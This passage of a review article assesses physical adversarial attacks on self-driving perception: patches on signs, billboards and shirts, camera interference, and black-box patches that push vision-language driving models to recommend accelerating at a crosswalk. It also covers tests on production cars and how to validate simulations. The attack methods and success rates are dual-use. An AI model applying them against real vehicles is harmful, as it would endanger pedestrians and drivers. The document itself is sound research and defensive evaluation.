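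The car stopped for the pattern on a signpost as it would for a real stop sign. When the pattern was on one pedestrian's shirt, the car never stopped in ten runs, partly because a shirt is much smaller than a sign. The pattern was then split between two pedestrians whose shirts lined up in the camera's view. The car drove on when the pedestrians stood still, but stopped in up to 50% of runs when they walked along at about the car's speed.

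If that figure also comes from ten runs, its 95% interval is about 24% to 76%. The comparison between standing and walking is more informative than the rate because the pattern and its combined size stayed the same. But the attack works only at low speeds, because the pedestrians have to keep up with the car.

### Disturbing the camera during a whole drive

Liao and colleagues had used single photographs to test the coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to disturb the cameras of two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, while they drove through CARLA. It also tested blur, which imitates the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser, and a digital attack that adds faint traces of false objects. Both agents also use lidar, which was left undisturbed.

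The route was 1,130 metres long, with dense traffic. The leaderboard's driving score combines the share of the route that the agent completes, $R$, with a factor $p_j$ for each type of infraction:

$$\mathrm{DS}=R\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. An agent that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores $100\times0.6^2=36$.

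The simulation ran at 20 frames per second, and the team disturbed either every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. The table shows the scores for blur and for the strongest interference.

| Disturbance | Frames affected | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | All | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
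| Strong interference | All | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Strong interference | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong interference | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Neither agent finished the route under continuous blur. Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route, while Interfuser got stuck after 9%. Working lidar did not keep either car safe, which supports the doubts about sensor fusion as a general defence.

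The results for interference are much harder to interpret. Transfuser drove perfectly with strong interference in every fourth frame, but scored only 21.6 when the interference affected far fewer frames. Interfuser scored better in three of its nine runs with interference than in its run without any. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a strip covers something important, but chance is at least as plausible. They report no repeated runs, and one collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40%. A small change in braking also changes the traffic that the car meets later, so two runs with the same disturbance could end very differently.

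This uncertainty affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that disturbing fewer than two frames per second can make driving dangerous. The runs with blur and false objects also support this conclusion for Transfuser, but one run per setting is too few to show how often it would happen. Interfuser scored poorly even without an attack because its safety controller made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues credit the same controller for Interfuser's smaller losses under attack.

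They also trained a small network to recognise disturbed images by comparing views from three cameras and two successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. But the test used the same three kinds of disturbance as the training, and the attacker did not try to evade the network, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would detect new or adapted attacks.

### Driving models that answer in words

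Some experimental systems describe a traffic scene and recommend an action using a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in CARLA.

In one scene, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses. A one-square-metre patch on a bus shelter advertisement is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other scene, the car drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a two-square-metre patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

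The attack was black-box. At each step, the program made 20 versions of the patch by adding different random noise to each, and 20 more by subtracting the same noise. It compared the model's answers and adjusted the patch in the directions that brought the answers closer in meaning to a target sentence. The 150 steps took about 6,000 versions of the patch. Changing one colour value at a time would take far more, since the smaller patch alone has almost 800,000 colour values.

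| Model | Unsafe recommendation, no attack | With patch, both scenes | Frames mentioning the pedestrian, without → with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% → 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% → 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% → 48.2% |

Recognising the pedestrian did not always lead to a safe recommendation. At the crosswalk, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames but recommended accelerating in 68.4%. If both percentages refer to the same frames, it did both in at least 16.6% of them, and a test of object detection alone would have counted those frames as safe.

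The errors were also strongly correlated from frame to frame, unlike the independent errors in the first example. Fernandez and colleagues sampled a frame every half second and found that the unsafe recommendation lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames. They conclude that requiring agreement over three to five frames would not stop the attack. This correlation is the main reason to take the success rates seriously.

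The highway numbers are slightly inconsistent, however. At 85 km/h, a car covers the 80 metres from which the billboard is visible in 3.4 seconds. That allows about seven frames at half-second intervals, but the average unsafe series for LeapVAD is 7.8 frames long. The car may have slowed down, or the sampling may have differed from the description.

The study judges an attack's success by what the model recommends, and it does not report collisions or lane departures. It also does not state the number of trials or compare the patch with an ordinary advertisement or random noise. The results show that a patch can change what these models recommend in two scenes, but they do not show how often a car would crash.

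### Large studies and case studies

None of the closed-loop tests above is large. Wang and colleagues used several detectors and speeds, but only one simulated city and ten runs per case. Wong and colleagues studied two places, Sahu and colleagues one route, and Fernandez and colleagues two scenes. Such case studies can show that an attack affects braking or that a rule blocks it, but they cannot provide a reliable violation rate for a whole town. Measuring a rate near 70% to within 5 percentage points would take over 300 independent approaches, preferably at many different junctions.

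Larger studies exist, but they leave out part of the driving task. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) added patches to 992 street images from nuScenes and questioned 12 general-purpose models about them. In the main test, the patches were meant to make the models report a stop sign, and they succeeded on 14.5% of images with Claude Sonnet 4, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 40.3% with GPT-4o. An earlier patch method designed for simpler vision models reached at most 1.5% on these three. The sample is large enough for clear comparisons, but the models answered questions about still images and did not control a car. *PhysPatch* also designed a new patch for each image, so these rates do not show how often a single printed patch would work as a car approached it.

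*Off the Rails* (2026) comes closer to measuring driving by testing patches against end-to-end planners on half of the recorded drives in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores the path a planner proposes. A single patch used across all these drives lowered the score of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%. The planner did much worse under digital attacks, so the paper attributes the small drop to the limits of a single patch, not to the planner's robustness. On one selected drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never made a planner leave the road or enter the wrong lane. Patches can therefore have serious effects on a selected drive even when their average effect over many drives is small.

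Shared software could make larger closed-loop studies easier. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a test platform built on CARLA with 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. It includes 10 perception models, 5 decision models trained by trial and error, 4 end-to-end models and 3 models based on language models. A user can run a test entirely in software, connect real computing hardware or a driving cockpit, or pass the simulator's commands to a physical vehicle. The platform can also record a human driver's brain activity, eye movements and decisions to take over.

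For physical attacks such as FCA, the platform by Liu and colleagues draws the altered object with a differentiable renderer and the street with CARLA. In tests by Suryanto and colleagues, this combination overstated FCA's effect. Liu and colleagues say their platform connects to two driving programs, two small laboratory vehicles and five commercial car models. They report no attack results, so the platform's value for measuring risk depends on tests that others can repeat.

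## How well do simulated results predict what happens to real vehicles?

A simulated success rate carries over to a real vehicle only if the simulation reproduces everything between the printed pattern and the vehicle's reaction. The table shows how each omission usually affects the measured success of a finished pattern.

| Omitted or simplified | Usual effect on the success rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
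| Geometry | Too high at steep angles | The pattern keeps a frontal look that a real one would lose |
| Printed colour | Too high | The file contains colours and fine detail that a printer cannot produce |
| Light | Usually too high | Shade, glare and reflections reduce a real pattern's contrast |
| Camera processing | Usually too high | Noise, blur and compression remove fine detail |
| The vehicle's own perception model | Usually too high | Researchers test the pattern on the model they designed it against |
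| The vehicle's other software | Too high for hidden signs, too low for false ones | Some cars remember a sign after detecting it briefly |

A simplification can also have the opposite effect if it weakens the pattern itself, as inaccurate geometry during optimisation can. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, measured this in CARLA with patches on two roadside billboards. They used mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the area that either covers, for each class, and averages the results. Patches optimised with random shifts and sizes lowered the mIoU of the segmentation model DDRNet by 0.3 percentage points more than random patterns did. Patches optimised with the exact position of each billboard lowered it by 9.3 points.

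The choice of model can matter even more. In the *Supplementary material for the paper "Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation"* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues report that the model BiSeNet had an mIoU of 0.31 in one CARLA scene with the patch made for it. With patches made for either of two other models, it scored 0.44, the same as with a random pattern. A patch can therefore have a clear effect in a white-box simulation of an open model but lose it on a car that uses a different model.

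Errors can also cancel out. If missing glare raises the measured success rate by 10 points and a weak attack algorithm lowers it by 10, the overall rate is right by accident. On a cloudy day, the simulated rate will be too low because only the error from the weak algorithm remains.

### The same attack in photographs, in CARLA and on a street

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested one kind of attack in three increasingly realistic settings. They began with Cityscapes, a collection of urban driving photographs, optimising a patch for each model on 250 photographs and testing it on 500 others. In the CARLA simulator, they optimised a separate patch for each of three billboards, then loaded it into the simulator, which rendered it as part of the scene.

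The next table shows how many percentage points of mIoU each model lost, compared with a random patch. The Cityscapes figures are for the smallest patch, 150 by 300 pixels, and the CARLA figures are averages over the three billboards.

| Model | Cityscapes, no EOT | Cityscapes, EOT | CARLA, no EOT | CARLA, EOT | CARLA, exact placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 16 | 12 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
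| BiSeNet | 24 | 18 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| DDRNet | 18 | 8 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 8.0 |

Patches made without EOT had the largest effect in the photographs and almost none in CARLA. Someone comparing the two methods only on photographs would therefore have chosen the one that works worse in CARLA. With EOT, the effect was about three quarters smaller in CARLA than in the photographs for ICNet and BiSeNet but nearly the same for DDRNet, so no single correction factor can convert results from one setting to the other.

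The averages also don't show how much the results varied by location. With exact placement, BiSeNet lost 13 points at the first billboard and 2 at each of the others.

Some of the shrinkage comes from differences between the two test setups. The billboard patches in CARLA were 7.5 metres wide and appear 300 pixels wide through its default camera only from about 26 metres away, so their size in the image often differed from that of the Cityscapes patches. Nesti and colleagues also had to retrain the models on CARLA images. Without an attack, the retrained models still scored only 0.47 to 0.64 in the three CARLA scenes, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 on Cityscapes. Some Cityscapes classes never occur in the CARLA scenes and usually score zero with or without a patch. If a quarter of the classes always score zero, a 10-point loss on the others lowers the average by only 7.5 points.

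For the street test, Nesti and colleagues drove through their city with an action camera on the dashboard and collected 1,000 images. They had no correct labels for these images, so they optimised the patch to disrupt the predictions ICNet made without it. They printed the patch as a 1-by-2-metre poster and photographed it near their laboratory, along with a random poster of the same size. The optimised poster changed ICNet's output over a considerable area around it, and the random one did not. Parts of the picture far from the poster stayed correct, and the effect weakened as the camera moved away.

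The paper reports no score for this test, so nobody can calculate how much of the effect was lost between CARLA and the street. The abstract nevertheless concludes that the attacks are "notably less effective in the real world". This may well be true, but the poster had only a fourteenth of the area of a CARLA billboard patch, and the test used one optimised poster against one model, which was the least affected in CARLA. Elsewhere the paper says that it does not investigate the transfer from CARLA to the real world.

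The supplement lists likely causes of a gap between simulated and real results: printers and cameras smooth out noisy patterns, pasted patches have unrealistic brightness and colour, and CARLA's images lack camera noise and the small imperfections of real surfaces. In their main experiments, Nesti and colleagues used the smoothness term, which they found crucial for transfer to the real world, but set the weight of the printability term to zero. They did not test printed patches with and without each term, so they did not measure how much each cause matters.

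An attack that lowers mIoU only slightly can still be harmful. In some CARLA images, parts of the pavement disappeared from ICNet's output when the billboard was close, although the network's average score barely changed.

### Thirty attacks on four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tests complete commercial systems. It comes from largely the same group as the stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues. The team borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but named five candidates: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

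The team chose the attacks by Eykholt, Zhao and Jia, the three published hiding attacks that had already fooled detectors other than their original targets. None of the original groups had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and asked those groups for advice. For each attack and type of sign, the team optimised one sticker pattern against YOLO v5 and another against Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two models and five car-and-sign pairs gave 30 combinations.

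They drove each combination three times on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign and travelled at 5 mph, the speed limit there. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign.

All the cars recognised the clean signs every time. Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) succeeded, while the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% on other models. The two were Eykholt's attack made with Faster R-CNN and Zhao's made with YOLO v5. Both targeted the stop sign on the car that recognised both kinds of sign, and each worked in all three runs.

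The two averages measure different things. The 18.9% for Eykholt's attack is the share of video frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the stickered sign outdoors, whereas the cars' results count whole drives. Three runs also leave an attack's success rate uncertain. An attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate of up to 56%, and one that succeeds in all three could have a rate as low as 44%. The team argue that a few more runs would probably have given the same results, because they never saw a mixed outcome. That is plausible for runs on the same afternoon, but the runs are weak evidence of what would happen on another day or with a new print of the same pattern.

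The team estimates that its findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is the combined sales share of the five candidate brands, although the team tested four cars. It rests on the assumption that every model of a brand uses the same system.

Earlier tests had each used a single car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims that altered signs consistently misled one commercial system in real driving. Jia's team had also reported success against a car, whose model they did not name, but the rebuilt version of their attack failed on all four cars. Success or failure on one car is therefore weak evidence about others.

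### How a car's memory changes the success rate

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still reacted in every trial as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for at most about three seconds after the last detection, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

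To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work during the whole approach. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. The team express this with two new measures:

$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j),\qquad m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise a sign. These three values divide the approach into $m$ stretches. In stretch $j$, a hiding attack succeeds in a share $f_j$ of the frames, and a false-sign attack succeeds in a share $a_j$. SysHA estimates how often the hiding attack works against the whole system, and SysAA estimates this for the false-sign attack. With five stretches and every share at 50%, SysHA is 3% and SysAA is 97%.

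The team reprinted the hiding attacks and tested them outdoors against open models at distances of up to 30 metres. The table compares their average success over all distances with SysHA and includes the results from the cars.

| Attack | Target model: average → SysHA | Six other models: average → SysHA | Successful combinations on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt | 56.8% → 6.6% | 42.6% → 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
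| Zhao | 87.1% → 45.1% | 38.9% → 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia | 47.5% → 5.2% | 35.7% → 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

Jia's attack shows why the average can mislead. Against its intended target, it hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 metres, but in only 3% between 15 and 20 metres. A car that remembers the signs it detects would almost certainly have recorded this one before coming within 5 metres.

The measure used can also change which attack looks stronger. By average success per frame, Zhao's hiding attack looks stronger than the same team's false-sign attack. When memory is taken into account, the false sign succeeds 88% of the time against the target model and 64% against the others, compared with 45% and 12% for hiding. The team did not test false signs on the four cars. According to the team's overview, Sato, Yue and colleagues tested them in 2024 on one Tesla model.

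SysHA depends heavily on $t$, the time the car needs to memorise the sign, and the experiments show only that $t$ is one second or less. For an attack that hides the sign in 80% of frames at every distance, and a car approaching from 30 metres at 30 mph, SysHA is about 61% if $t$ is a full second but 0.005% if $t$ is a twentieth of a second. The team averaged over this range of times and over three speeds, so the percentages in the table partly reflect that choice. Multiplying the shares also treats the stretches as independent. If a pattern tends to work either throughout an approach or not at all, the true success rate is higher than SysHA.

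The low speed on the car park roof probably made the attacks less successful. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. For the same attack and a memorising time of one second, SysHA is 0.7% at 5 mph and 44% at 30 mph. The 6.7% may therefore understate the danger on a road.

The cars' results also show that memory cannot be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, while the car fooled by two of them did remember stop signs. The cars' perception models must also differ, but the team could not inspect them.

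Simulating an open detector could not have revealed the memory, because the memory is in the software that receives the detector's output. Running YOLO v5 on a million more images would only have made the estimate of its error rate more precise. Researchers learned of the memory by hiding a sign from real cars, and simulators can include such a memory now that it is known. An open model also could not have shown which car was vulnerable. Eykholt's attack had transferred poorly between research models but worked every time on one production car.

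Wang and colleagues had already partly addressed this problem in their earlier study by feeding detection rates from printed signs into a simulated car. This replaces the simulated camera and light with measurements, but the researchers still choose the tracker and planner.

### How to validate a simulation

A sound validation starts with matched trials. Researchers print a pattern, photograph it from known positions, and simulate it from the same positions in the same light. They also need photographs and simulations with no pattern and with a random pattern, to separate the attack's effect from ordinary errors. Then they run the same perception model on each pair and compare the outcomes. The 44 photograph pairs behind REAP provide matched images, but Hingun and colleagues compared corners and pixel values instead of detections.

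For each pair, the attack either succeeds in both versions, fails in both, or succeeds in only one. If $b$ of $n$ pairs succeed only in simulation and $c$ only in reality, the simulation's error is

$$\Delta=\frac{b-c}{n}$$

and the share of pairs that disagree is $(b+c)/n$. Both numbers matter, because $\Delta$ is zero whenever $b=c$, however many pairs disagree.

Researchers should report these numbers for each range of distance, angle and light. Yuan and Zhang found almost equal overall rates for printed and rendered patches, but large differences at distances of 3 metres or more.

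They should also decide in advance how large an error they will accept. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points and a fifth of the pairs disagree. If the true error is zero, about 77 independent pairs make the 95% interval for $\Delta$ narrow enough. Testing three distances, three angles and two kinds of light gives 18 conditions, which would need almost 1,400 pairs. A team can collect that many images in a few days, although pairs from the same sign and afternoon provide less information than independent ones. Whole drives take much longer. The team with the production cars needed over two hours per car to test 14 signs with three runs each, so 77 runs per sign would take more than 50 hours per car.

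The final comparison needs signs, places and days that were not used to adjust the simulation. Otherwise the simulation may fit the calibration photographs but fail elsewhere. Yuan and Zhang used their matched photographs to decide at which distances to trust the renders. That is reasonable, but confirming the choice would require new photographs.

Many studies use simulation to compare attacks or defences, so a validation should also check whether it preserves their order. One measure is Kendall's rank correlation,

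$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{k(k-1)/2}$$

where $k$ is the number of attacks, $C$ is the number of pairs of attacks that simulation and reality put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in the opposite order. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means reversed ones. With four attacks there are six pairs, so a single swap lowers $\tau$ from 1 to 0.67. A simulation can overstate every attack by 20 points and still rank them correctly, which is enough for choosing the strongest attack but not for estimating risk. The Cityscapes test failed even this weaker requirement when compared with CARLA, since it put patches without EOT ahead of patches with it.

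### What regulators ask of virtual tests

Vehicle regulators have a similar problem with simulation in general. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops vehicle rules that many countries apply, has published guidelines for validating automated driving systems through a combination of virtual tests, track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring of vehicles in use. A manufacturer that relies on simulation has to show that the simulation is credible in five respects: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the purpose. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require this kind of credibility assessment. UNECE's timetable called for a vote in June 2026 on a global regulation for automated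 driving systems.

The credibility assessment covers the quality of the simulation and does not require tests with adversarial patterns. A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks and requires manufacturers to assess and manage threats. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, but the example given is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor rather than a sticker on a road sign.

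A manufacturer could show that its simulator reproduces ordinary signs well without ever testing a patched one. Accuracy on ordinary signs does not guarantee accuracy on patches, because a patch depends on fine detail and contrast that a detector hardly needs to recognise a clean sign. To assess patch attacks in simulation, the manufacturer would also need matched trials with printed patterns.
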